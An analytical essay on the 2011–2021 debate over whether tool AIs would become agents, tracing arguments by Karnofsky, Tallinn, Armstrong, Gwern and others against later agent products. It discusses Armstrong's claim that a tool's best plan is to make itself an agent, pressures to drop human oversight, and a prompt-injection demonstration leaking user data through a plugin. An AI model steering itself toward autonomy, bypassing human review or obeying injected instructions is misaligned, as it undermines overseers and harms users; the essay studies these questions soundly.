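# How fast the tool AI debate before 2022 implied that AI tools would become agents

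## The tool and agent debate, and how an argument without a date implies a pace

Tool AI and agent AI are two ways people might use very capable AI. A tool AI works out an answer or a plan, shows it to a person, and stops. An agent AI works out a plan and then carries it out. Between 2011 and 2021, a fairly small group of writers, most of them worried about the dangers of advanced AI, argued over which to plan for. Some thought AI would stay a tool, at least by default, and that this was good news, since a person who has to perform every step can also refuse. Others thought AI would not stay a tool, because somebody would let it carry out its plans.

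These writers made many claims about what people will do once AI is good enough, but hardly any of them said when. This makes the debate hard to check against events. Still, a writer who says what people will do at some level of capability has committed to a pace, if only relative to the progress of the technology. We have to infer that pace without adding to what the writer claimed.

### Tool, oracle and agent

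Google Maps was the standard example of a tool. The example goes back to *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a discussion between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. They debated the value of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) built one of his main objections to the institute around the example. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

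Google Maps scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and other factors, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings and get another route, print the route, or ignore it. The program does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that every application he knew of worked essentially this way, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka. IBM's quiz program Watson did play on *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers, with a score for each, and let a person give the answer.

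He expressed the difference as two short sets of instructions. In both, the first step is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool's second step is to summarise that calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. The agent's second step is "Execute Action A."

In the 2011 emails Karnofsky had already written out the tool version as a toy program. It turns the user's request into a scoring function U, goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts what would follow from each one given D, and keeps the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. In compressed form:

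best action = the A that maximises U(predict(A, D))

A tool's program ends by reporting the best action to the user. Karnofsky argued that a programmer who can separate calculating an action from executing it can have the program report the action instead, and he believed this held for most or all modern software. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He described AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

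Oracle AI, which only answers questions, is an older idea that overlaps with tool AI enough to cause confusion. Tallinn, passing on a classification from a forthcoming book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. In 2011 Karnofsky was happy to call his imagined Google Maps AGI a form of oracle. By 2012 he wanted to keep the two terms separate, because his tool had no wants. The discussions of oracles he had seen, he wrote, described either an AI with its own goals that people keep in a box, or an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully.

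That contrast combines two tests, whether the system has a goal that it tries to maximise and who performs the action. The second is more useful for a question about pace, because an outsider can see whether a person or a program turns the wheel but can't see whether a route planner has a goal. By that test, Tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. Agent AI carries out the actions it selects without a person approving each one. Oracle AI only answers questions, and writers often picture it as a confined agent. Agentization is the process by which people give systems they had used as tools the means and permission to act.

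The line between tool and agent is blurry in places. In a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wonders whether Google Maps is a "secret agent". He points out that Google doubtless runs constant experiments on its users to increase usage, and that many drivers follow the directions blindly, which changes traffic. Google Maps is still a tool if the test is who acts, since the drivers do the driving, but drivers who never question a route provide little supervision.

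### The main texts

- May and June 2011: Karnofsky and Tallinn talk by phone on 10 May and by email until 24 June; Tallinn describes a "master" program that would make a question-answering system act.
- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky posts his essay on the Singularity Institute to the forum LessWrong.
- 2012: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replies. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, sums up two of his points: tool AI is not trivial, and it is not obviously the way AGI should or will come about.
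- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), replies that nearly the whole difficulty lies in getting the tool to summarise its plans well.
- 4 July 2014: Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could find is to turn the tool into an agent.
- 2014: Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, compares oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and warns that a tool with a powerful enough internal search may start to behave like an agent.
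- About 2014: Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy survey proposals for dealing with the risks of AGI, oracles among them.
- 2016, with later revisions: Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence.
- 2019: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence comes from many task-focused services and agents are one kind of product.
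- 12 January 2019: Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), answers that the first strongly superhuman AGI is more likely to be an open-ended agent.
- 2021: Joe Carlsmith, in a report on power-seeking AI, considers how strong the incentives are to build systems that plan and act, with 2070 as his horizon.

The debate rarely gives dates. Carlsmith's 2070 is the horizon for a whole chain of events, and the figures from 2011 and 2012 concern when AGI would arrive, not when people would let their tools act. Karnofsky described the Singularity Institute as seeing some chance of AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. In June 2011, Tallinn gave it at least a 10 percent chance within two decades, or by 2031, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable. When Tallinn asked him to put a number on his remark that AGI was very far in the future, Karnofsky explained that he had meant far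 "more in technology terms than in time terms". He expected people to create a lot of useful, narrow AIs first, even if AGI came within 20 years. Most of the debate likewise measures progress in capabilities, so readers have to work out the years themselves.

### Start, lag and ceiling

An argument without a date can still specify three things. The start is the capability level at which agentization begins. The lag is the time between AI reaching that level and people actually using agents. The ceiling is the set of decisions that people will keep for themselves however capable the systems become. A writer may state one of these and leave the others open. Anything a reader fills in is an inference and should be labeled as one.

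Ngo gives an unusually clear starting point, defined by AI capability in one particular job. He wrote that when a chief executive can't improve on the strategic advice of one AI, or on another AI's way of implementing it, there is no reason to have that chief executive any more. He expected "significant pressure" to take people out of the loop for efficiency, which might suggest a short lag, but he didn't say how long it would be. Drexler comes close to stating a ceiling when he claims in a chapter title that competitive pressures provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems.

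Armstrong wrote in 2014 that the smarter the AI, the better the plan of turning it into an agent, but he gave no date or threshold for the change. A commenter asked him at what point tools start to become agents and offered three possibilities: each generation might be slightly more prone to it than the last, it might begin after a particular invention, or it might come as a sudden breakthrough without incremental development. These possibilities imply very different paces, and Armstrong's post is compatible with all of them.

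With a start and a lag in hand, the date is a matter of addition:

date of agent use = date at which capability reaches the start + lag

The first term on the right comes from the record of AI progress or, for someone writing in 2012, from a forecast of it, rather than from the argument.

In an invented example, two accountants, Ana and Ben, each write an essay in 2015 concluding that companies will let software pay invoices without a clerk approving each payment. Ana thinks companies will do this once the software makes no more mistakes than a trainee clerk. Ben thinks they will wait until it catches frauds that an experienced auditor would miss. Both allow two years for companies to change their procedures. If software reaches Ana's threshold in 2022 and Ben's in 2045, Ana's essay implies 2024 and Ben's implies 2047, a 23-year difference that someone comparing only their conclusions would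 miss.

The 23-year gap also depends on how fast software improved. If software had gone from trainee to auditor in three years, the gap would have been three years, without any change to the essays. Faster software would not shorten a lag in the same way. If Ana had thought that regulators would need twenty years, her date would be 2042, however fast the software improved after 2022. If Ben adds that a finance director will always sign the annual accounts in person, he is setting a ceiling, and automatic invoice payments are not evidence for or against it, however many there are.

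### Three grades of agentization

Ana and Ben at least had the same event in mind, but "tools will become agents" can describe different events. It can mean that someone builds an agent, as when a hobbyist connects the route planner to the steering of one car. It can also mean that people hand over whole tasks, as when a taxi firm runs its fleet without drivers, or high-level decisions, as when a city lets the software decide where to build roads.

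A claim like the one about the hobbyist's car needs only a single case to be true. Tallinn's master program belongs at this grade, and so does Gwern's remark that people's preferences differ, so some will inevitably choose to use agents. Since one willing person is enough, it seems fair to infer an early start and a short lag, though neither writer said so.

A single working agent shows little about whether agents are in common use. The relevant evidence would be how much work people hand to AI systems from start to finish, and how long those tasks are. Gwern's economic argument, that the person in the loop becomes the slow and expensive part of the process, is mainly about common use.

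Handing the road plan to software transfers authority. People can delegate thousands of tasks and still make every decision about which ones are worth doing, so there can be a lot of automation at the taxi firm's grade and none at the city's. Ngo's chief executive example and Drexler's chapter title both concern high-level decisions, but they support opposite conclusions.

Karnofsky's "default picture" is harder to place. He allowed that some software can run in an agent mode, as Watson did, so the hobbyist's car does not bear on his claim. His phrase most naturally refers to what people ordinarily build and use, which puts the claim closest to handing over whole tasks. That placement is also an inference, and another reader could reasonably make a different one.

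### Two rules against hindsight

People who know how things turned out tend to find the outcome in the old texts. In April 2023, a few weeks after the release of the language model GPT-4, West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could now score the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, found it pretty clear that the default path led to the agents the institute had worried about. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted and yet were "extremely non-agentic". After rereading the 2012 essay, Addison added that Karnofsky seemed to be arguing quite narrowly against the idea that AI is *necessarily* agentic, which appeared to match the world of 2023. Habryka disputed the "extremely", and RobertM considered the whole distinction confused.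 The commenters were discussing the same short texts, but they disagreed about which claim the texts contained and what "agentic" meant.

One rule is to rely only on wording that existed before 2022. This matters most for Gwern's essay, which he kept revising. One footnote mentions GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later. Elsewhere he writes that one danger had seemed "mostly theoretical" to him until he saw how well GPT-3, released in 2020, could imitate agents. That passage is early enough to use, but only as evidence of what he thought after seeing GPT-3, not of what he predicted in 2016. (The essay's dates also need checking, since it puts Karnofsky's essay in May 2013, a year late.) The rule also applies when people change their minds. Buck, another commenter in West's thread, noted that Karnofsky's beliefs on this topic had changed a lot since 2012. Karnofsky's later beliefs are therefore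 a poor guide to what he had committed himself to in 2012.

The other rule is to say what observation would have counted against a reading, because a reading that fits every outcome implies no pace. Kokotajlo did this for his own view in the same thread. He wrote that he would count himself as very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions with humans out of the loop, and could not learn as they went along. He added the condition that none of this be the result of people coordinating to slow progress towards agents. Without that condition, an effective ban would have looked like evidence that tools win on their merits.

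Readers of the older arguments mostly have to infer such tests from whatever start, lag or ceiling the writer supplied. A short lag after Ngo's start would look less likely if companies kept their chief executives in charge for many years after those executives had stopped improving on the AI's advice. Drexler's ceiling would be in doubt if companies handed strategic decisions to AI under competitive pressure and prospered. Evidence against Karnofsky's default picture would be that the most capable systems in ordinary use mostly executed their own plans, or that programmers could not separate the calculating from the executing. Armstrong's slope is harder to test. Years of capable tools that never suggest becoming agents might only mean that the tools were not yet smart enough, so any test of pace first needs a threshold, which Armstrong did not supply.

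## How little engineering it takes to make a predictor act

The simplest argument that tools will become agents is that a program that can already work out the best action needs very little extra code to perform it, so somebody will soon write that code. Tallinn made this argument to Karnofsky in their 2011 emails, and they never agreed about it.

### The master program

On 12 May, two days after their phone call, Karnofsky suggested that a system that only predicts and reports could appear suddenly. Once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers passed humans at it almost overnight, without rewriting their own code, and the same might happen with prediction.

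Tallinn replied on 13 May. He allowed that such an oracle might never try to improve itself, but he thought the situation was inherently unstable. Somebody could, on purpose or through a bug, connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program would send the packets, so the oracle would still only be answering questions.

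Karnofsky replied the same day with a two-line program that computes a prediction and prints it. On 15 May he gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The longer toy program, which scores possible actions, followed on 18 May. Karnofsky and Tallinn both treated its prediction function as the important part, and Karnofsky wrote that only this function needed to do anything beyond the capabilities of current humans and computers. It seems to follow, though he didn't say so, that everything around the predictor is ordinary programming, including whatever happens to the highest-scoring action.

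Karnofsky's program calculates the best action from a fixed data set, reports it, and stops. A programmer can turn it into an agent without changing the calculation, by writing a master program that performs the action, adds the result to the data, and runs the calculation again. Neither the acting nor the feedback is hard to program when the agent works over the internet.

On 25 May Tallinn asked whether adding such a main loop would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely". His doubt was about what the loop could achieve. He thought a program that could only send packets might not get as much done as a well-funded, able-bodied human, although the arguments that it would find a way to do so were probably correct.

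That concedes most of "neither easy", so the argument depends mainly on "nor tempting". Karnofsky defended the second claim by imagining himself as a greedy owner of the system who immediately set about taking control of the world. He might even have the system repeatedly modify its own predictor and recalculate its plan until the plan was fast and certain enough, but the system would then display the plan to him. The last thing he would want was for it to take its own actions. On 22 June he extended this to people in general, saying they don't hook software up to an acting agent "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". By 24 June he thought that he and Tallinn disagreed more about how people would use such an AI than about computer science.

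### What each man's view implies about the lag

Neither Tallinn nor Karnofsky said how long the lag would be, so these estimates are inferred from their views. On Tallinn's view, the lag after a good predictor appears lasts until one person with access wants to write a short program and finishes it, which suggests days or weeks. On Karnofsky's view, it lasts until people are very confident that the connection is safe, which could take years or never happen.

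How soon the first agent appears depends a good deal on how many people have access to the system. Karnofsky mostly pictured a single owner or a small team with perhaps a week's head start on everybody else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access has a one in a thousand chance each week of connecting the system to something that lets it act. With one owner, the average wait is 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If a thousand people have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does it in a given week is 1 − 0.999^1000, about 63 percent, and the average wait is under two weeks. Karnofsky could therefore be right that almost every reasonable person would be reluctant to do this, and Tallinn could still be right about how soon the first agent appears.

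Real systems so far are an imperfect test of either view, because Tallinn and Karnofsky were discussing an AI smarter than any human team. Someone who connects a weak model so that it can act may be very confident that it is safe because it can't do much. Loops quickly built around weak models fit Tallinn's expectation, but they count against Karnofsky's only if the builders thought the connection was unsafe and made it anyway.

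### Armstrong's shortcut

In Karnofsky's story, a person has to think of connecting the tool. If Armstrong was right that a tool's best plan is usually to become an agent, the idea might come from the tool's own output. He argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good plan makes efficient use of the user's resources, including the AI. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or just lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Armstrong counted the second as an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

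One commenter objected that a tool told to do some finite task and stop would stop. Someone replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. A defender of the argument conceded that it was certain to hold only in a toy setup, and that the real question was how far it applied to actual systems. Somebody else asked how to keep humans from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

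With Armstrong's mechanism, somebody would think of turning a tool into an agent sooner, and a user who sees a much better plan on the screen has more reason to overcome any reluctance. The early history of language-model agents provides little evidence about this mechanism, because people had the idea well before any model was good enough to recommend it usefully.

### GPT-3 gets a command line and a browser

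GPT-3 is a reasonable starting point for the timeline. It is a language model, which predicts how a text will continue, and it could take on many new tasks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an API for it, which let other people's programs send the model text and get text back.

Gwern later recalled that within a few weeks, still in June, somebody had connected the API to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. If Gwern has the month right, this happened at most 19 days after the API's release. A command line is where a user types instructions to the operating system, so a program that can write to it can do much of what the user can.

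Gwern's story is plausible, since only a small step separates printing a command from running it, but two reports from the time don't show anyone taking that step in June. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI's GPT-3*, a newsletter item written soon after the launch, lists turning plain language into commands for Bash, a standard command-line program, among the model's abilities. The model only translates, and a person still has to run the command. The newsletter also reported that only a few vetted organisations had access. The wider private beta began in July, when, according to *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020), OpenAI started "drip-feeding" the software to people who had asked for it.

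OpenAI showed some of the reluctance Karnofsky expected. It required a review before any application could go live, asked how open-ended the application was, and listed keeping a human in the loop among the constraints that can make such applications safer.

On 17 August 2020, 67 days after the API launch, an independent researcher published a full design for an agent in *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020). Gao proposed prompting the model to list possible actions in the current situation and predict how much reward each sequence of actions would bring, then searching for the best sequence. The model would break the chosen action into smaller steps and translate them into code, shell commands or key presses for a computer to execute. It would also keep plain-text notes on what had happened so far. This is very close to Karnofsky's toy program, except that the prediction function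 is a language model and the program executes the chosen action instead of reporting it. Gao called the design more a thought experiment than something about to happen, because GPT-3 "just isn't good enough at world modelling".

On 17 June 2021, Sharif Shameem (2021) posted that he had given GPT-3 access to the Chrome browser with the objective "please buy me Airpods". Each prompt contained the objective, a simplified piece of the web page and the possible actions, such as clicking on an element. A whole page was too long for one prompt, so GPT-3 proposed an action in response to each of several prompts, then picked the best in response to another. Shameem did no extra training. GPT-3 reached the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

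### What the research versions cost to build

Six months later, in December 2021, OpenAI published a browsing agent that took far more work to build. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, clicking, scrolling and quoting. At each turn the model received a written summary of where it was and issued one command, up to 100 in the evaluation, before it wrote an answer with references. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, because a model trained only on ordinary text would not have learned the format of valid commands. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers.

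Shameem had managed without any of that by putting the possible actions in the prompt. The demonstrations and comparisons improved the quality of WebGPT's answers. Evaluators preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. WebGPT also doesn't fit neatly into either the tool or the agent category. It chose and carried out its own clicks without anyone approving them, but the user got an answer to read, as from an oracle.

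By October 2022 the engineering needed had fallen to a handful of examples. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used PaLM, a large Google model announced that April, without changing it. They showed it one to six worked examples in which a person had typed out thoughts alongside actions. The model then wrote its own thoughts and actions, and these went into the text it saw at the next step, along with the result of each action. A version of GPT-3 did better than PaLM in some of their tests, so the loop did not depend on Google's model.

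The results were mixed. Given only one or two examples, the model beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in a text game set in a house and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse when it could look things up (27.4 percent correct) than when it only reasoned from memory (29.4 percent). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the loop's wrong answers and attributed 47 percent to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23 percent to searches that returned nothing useful.

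Even ReAct's successes may have come partly from the examples in its prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to how closely those examples resembled the test task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt performance. If that is right, it was easy to build a loop that worked on tasks like those in its prompt, but such a loop is much less than a general agent.

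### Reasonable people and reckless toys

A December 2022 hobby project is a small but direct test of the claim "nor tempting to any reasonable person". *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022) describes a program that takes a question about the user's computer, has GPT-3 write a script that might find the answer, runs the script and has GPT-3 interpret the output. The developer calls running the script unchecked "the completely reckless part" and warns readers that they really should not use the program, but says it works remarkably well. The developer thought the connection was unsafe and made it anyway, for fun. Only one person's files were at stake, so the project is weak evidence of what people would do with a superhuman planner.

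On 23 March 2023, OpenAI launched a feature that let its chatbot ChatGPT use outside services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that language models can only emit text. The text may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". Twelve years earlier, Tallinn had called that process a master program. The first plugins connected ChatGPT to companies including Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. The launch came 113 days after the release of ChatGPT and nine days after the release of GPT-4.

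Safety concerns shaped this product. OpenAI let its web browser fetch pages but not submit forms, and ran the model's code in a sealed environment without internet access. Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI still launched to a small group of users, with safeguards that it said reduced some risks without eliminating them. By early June the software developer Simon Willison had seen a working demonstration in which a malicious web page got ChatGPT to leak a user's private data through a plugin. "Very confident in the safety" seems too strong a description of OpenAI's standard, because it released the product while it was still learning about the risks.

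Hobbyists were less careful. At the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that had the model set its own subtasks and work through them. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built a similar program, BabyAGI. According to a report in the discussion of *On AutoGPT*, a blog post about the program, people were trying AutoGPT around the clock in a voice chat, and the task they gave it most often was "make paperclips".

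The joke refers to a standard cautionary tale in AI safety, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips. Karnofsky mentioned this case in 2011, when he wrote that he worried more about a human using the system to gain control of the world than about somebody hooking it up to a "paperclip maximizer type user". The people in the voice chat presumably knew that nothing terrible would happen. Still, once thousands of people could connect a model to a loop, some of them immediately tried the example that was meant as a warning.

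*hubcap.php* (Willison, September 2023) describes a 24-line script by Dave Hulbert that takes a goal, asks a language model for the next shell command, runs it and repeats. The only trace of Karnofsky's reporting step is a three-second pause before each command, which gives the user time to cancel it with Ctrl+C.

### The gaps

In late 2024, the companies began releasing models and agents together. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic launched "computer use", which lets its model Claude look at screenshots and move the cursor, alongside the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that powered it. On 24 February 2025, it launched Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

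| Attempt or product | Date | Underlying model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line loop, as Gwern recalled it | June 2020 | GPT-3 API, 11 June 2020 | at most 19 days |
| Browser told to buy AirPods | 17 June 2021 | GPT-3 API | 371 days |
| WebGPT | December 2021 | GPT-3 API | 18 months |
| ReAct | October 2022 | PaLM, April 2022 | 6 months |
| "Ask a computer!" | December 2022 | GPT-3 API | 30 months |
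| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 113 days |
| AutoGPT | end of March 2023 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | about two weeks |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same day | none |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same day | none |

To test the claim that somebody will soon build an agent, we should look at the shortest gap for each model in this table. The long gaps matter little. Somebody with access could have written "Ask a computer!" in the summer of 2020, so its appearance 30 months after the API shows only that people kept building such things. The shortest gap for GPT-4 was at most about two weeks. For GPT-3 it was under three weeks, or about a year if we discount Gwern's recollection. All of these are much closer to the lag inferred from Tallinn's argument than to a long lag caused by caution.

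The zeros occur when a company trains a model to operate a computer and sells it that way, so no tool period separates the model's release from the agent's. Any hesitation, testing or delay happens inside the company before launch, and release dates don't show it.

### A loop that runs and a task that gets done

Tallinn's argument assumed a predictor that was already extremely good. Adding a trivial loop to a system that can out-plan any human team immediately produces a powerful agent. In that case, building an agent is almost the same as building one that people can hand whole tasks to.

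With the models of 2020 to 2023, the loops ran but mostly failed at long tasks. Karnofsky had suspected that a master program would lack ways to affect the world, but this was a fairly minor problem, since a program can do a lot with a browser and a shell. GPT-3 could click on anything Shameem's program showed it, but it mistakenly clicked on the privacy policy. The weak part was the predictor, which Karnofsky had taken for granted in his toy program.

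For the same reason, the short gaps in the table are poor evidence about when agents would come into common use. In June 2023 Willison (2023) was using ChatGPT's browsing and code-running modes every day, but he had not kept using any of the third-party plugins. OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and a reviewer for Android Authority had it shop at Walmart for the ingredients of a homemade pizza. The reviewer found it fascinating but at times compared it to a toddler struggling to walk. Willison had been writing about these systems since the days of 24-line scripts, but he did not report his "first success using a browser agent" to solve an actual problem until later in 2025, more than four years after Shameem had used GPT-3 to control Chrome. Willison used an extension that lets Claude operate the same browser.

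## When the human becomes the bottleneck

A person who has to approve every step costs money and takes time. Gwern called this the most common argument for expecting agents to replace tools. A hobbyist running a loop at home has little reason to count the time he spends approving steps, but a bank or an air force has to count its staff's time. The argument applies only to systems that can finish the task, because removing the person gains little if the system then gets stuck on something like a privacy policy.

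### The cost of asking

Karnofsky believed that every application he knew of essentially made suggestions to a person. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky listed software that acts without doing this. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without first suggesting the change to the user. Factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook such programs because they mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with users.

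He saw a trade-off between consulting a person and simply acting. A person's advice, he wrote, is usually too burdensome to get or not helpful enough. The exceptions were mostly jobs that machines couldn't yet do alone. With some theorem-proving programs, for example, a person suggests a route to a proof and the program follows it.

This suggests that tools would become agents separately for each job, when a person's advice was no longer worth the wait. That is an inference, because Yudkowsky was defending his institute against the charge of neglecting an obvious solution, not making a forecast. Most of his examples also involve small, frequent decisions that nobody would want to make by hand, so they are weak evidence about large decisions.

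Early in the debate, Sotala wrote that even if people could build a safe tool AI, "somebody would soon build an agent AI anyway." He argued that there would always be an incentive to build one, because an AI that acted by itself would do more for its owner. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, based much of their argument on competition. Some trading algorithms decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and even investors with longer horizons gain by moving before their competitors. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, and concluded that oracles were "unlikely to remain as pure oracles for long".

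Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same in any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. The operators of some missile defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The US military wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. That change would turn the robots from tool AI into agent AI. Desperation could have the same effect as competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's argument that someone who is dying, or losing a war, might rationally set a dangerous AI free for a small chance of survival.

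"Soon" and "not for long" both suggest a short lag, but neither specifies how short, and it is unclear at what capability level the lag begins.

### Amdahl's law

Gwern made the argument more precise with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. He gave the rule in words. The usual formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

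Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading. Suppose a program and a human overseer each account for half of each decision's delay, so p is 0.5. If the program becomes ten times faster, the firm trades about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the program becomes infinitely fast, the firm trades only twice as fast, because the overseer still takes as long as before. A competitor without an overseer has no such limit, and Gwern called the disadvantage crippling.

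The gain from removing the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a report takes nine hours to draft and a manager takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check shortens the job from ten hours to nine, making it about 1.1 times as fast. If software does the drafting ten times faster, the draft takes 54 minutes, and skipping the check makes the whole job 2.1 times as fast. If drafting is a hundred times faster, skipping the check makes the job about 12 times as fast, because the manager still takes an hour and the draft takes only about five minutes.

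For this reason Gwern thought it might be worthwhile to replace the person with an AI that was worse in many ways but better in a key one, such as speed or cost. On this view, replacement could begin before AI matched human quality. He added that users want results more than advice. Someone who opens Google Maps, for example, wants to be at the destination, ideally without driving.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, tried to estimate how large this incentive is for a whole economy. The paper simulates the years 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World" and an "Agent World". In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers, and its owners can copy it. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of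 the simulations, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Much of that difference follows from the setup, as Sytsma acknowledged. In the model, human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The model also assumes that the agents are safe. More interestingly, partial replacement brings much smaller gains than a research workforce of at least 90 percent AI agents. This looks like Amdahl's law again, with the remaining people slowing the whole process. Still, we can't tell from the size of the incentive how quickly people would act on it.

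### How long people stayed useful in chess

Besides slowing a tool down, a person might also make its results worse. Gwern's best example is Advanced Chess, in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the programs, but still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. Around 2007, in Gwern's account, more and more victories came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. After that, people contributed mostly by preparing openings.

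Coey (2026) gives later dates, writing that from 2005 to around 2014 the best AI-assisted players were better than either the best programs or the best people alone. Both accounts could be right if human mistakes had begun to decide many games while the best teams still had an edge.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People stayed useful for roughly ten years after that by Gwern's date, and for about seventeen by Coey's. This is a long time for a game with clear results, no regulator and no risk of harm. A person who plays worse than the program can still improve its results by catching some of its errors, so AI overtaking people is a poor guide to when they should stop checking it. They should stop when their corrections no longer outweigh their mistakes and their cost.

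Gwern also wrote that human error causes the overwhelming majority of aviation accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer, which implies that human oversight may already do more harm than good. But pilots take over when the autopilot can't handle a situation, and accident counts leave out the ones they prevented. Chess is better evidence because programs can play the same game with and without a person.

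### What could keep people in the loop

Gwern expected people to systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He wrote that adoption might slow or stop because of unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of rare disasters, or worries about many systems failing together, as when somebody hacks a whole fleet of drones, but that "the pressure will always be there."

These exceptions are sensible, but without numbers they make the claim very hard to test, because a reader could credit the pressure if agents spread and cite an exception if they don't.

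Gwern uses a military example to show how exceptions wear away. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve actions without properly reviewing them. The Pentagon had insisted that it would always keep a person in the decision, yet by 2019, he wrote, its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. Those papers don't show that such weapons were deployed. But the example does identify a cause other than speed, which is that the number of machines can grow faster than the number of people available to watch them.

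Removing people is also risky. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up losses while people struggled to work out what was wrong and step in. He was not surprised, because he thought no firm in that business could have kept many people in its loops and stayed profitable.

A bottleneck can also make people more valuable. Coey describes a firm whose output is the smaller of two quantities, A and B, where AI can produce A but not B. Once A is plentiful, more of it adds nothing, and the people who produce B prosper. In his example, B includes everything that keeps the firm focused on what the market rewards, including taste. Gwern's trading firm removes its overseer because the program can already make the trades alone. If the overseer supplied judgement that the program lacked, a faster program would give the firm a reason to hire more overseers. The economic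 argument therefore holds only if AI can do the person's part of the job or the job doesn't need that part.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a reply to Gwern among others, disputes that the incentive to build agents means they will be built. It presents Gwern's argument as a coordination problem, in which society would have to agree never to build agents, and calls that argument backwards. But many of the decisions that determine how fast tools become agents are smaller. A company can decide whether to keep paying somebody to check invoices without coordinating with anyone.

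### A rule for dropping the reviewer

None of these writers put a number on "considerably worse". The rule below, which nobody in the debate proposed, uses invented figures to illustrate what such a number depends on.

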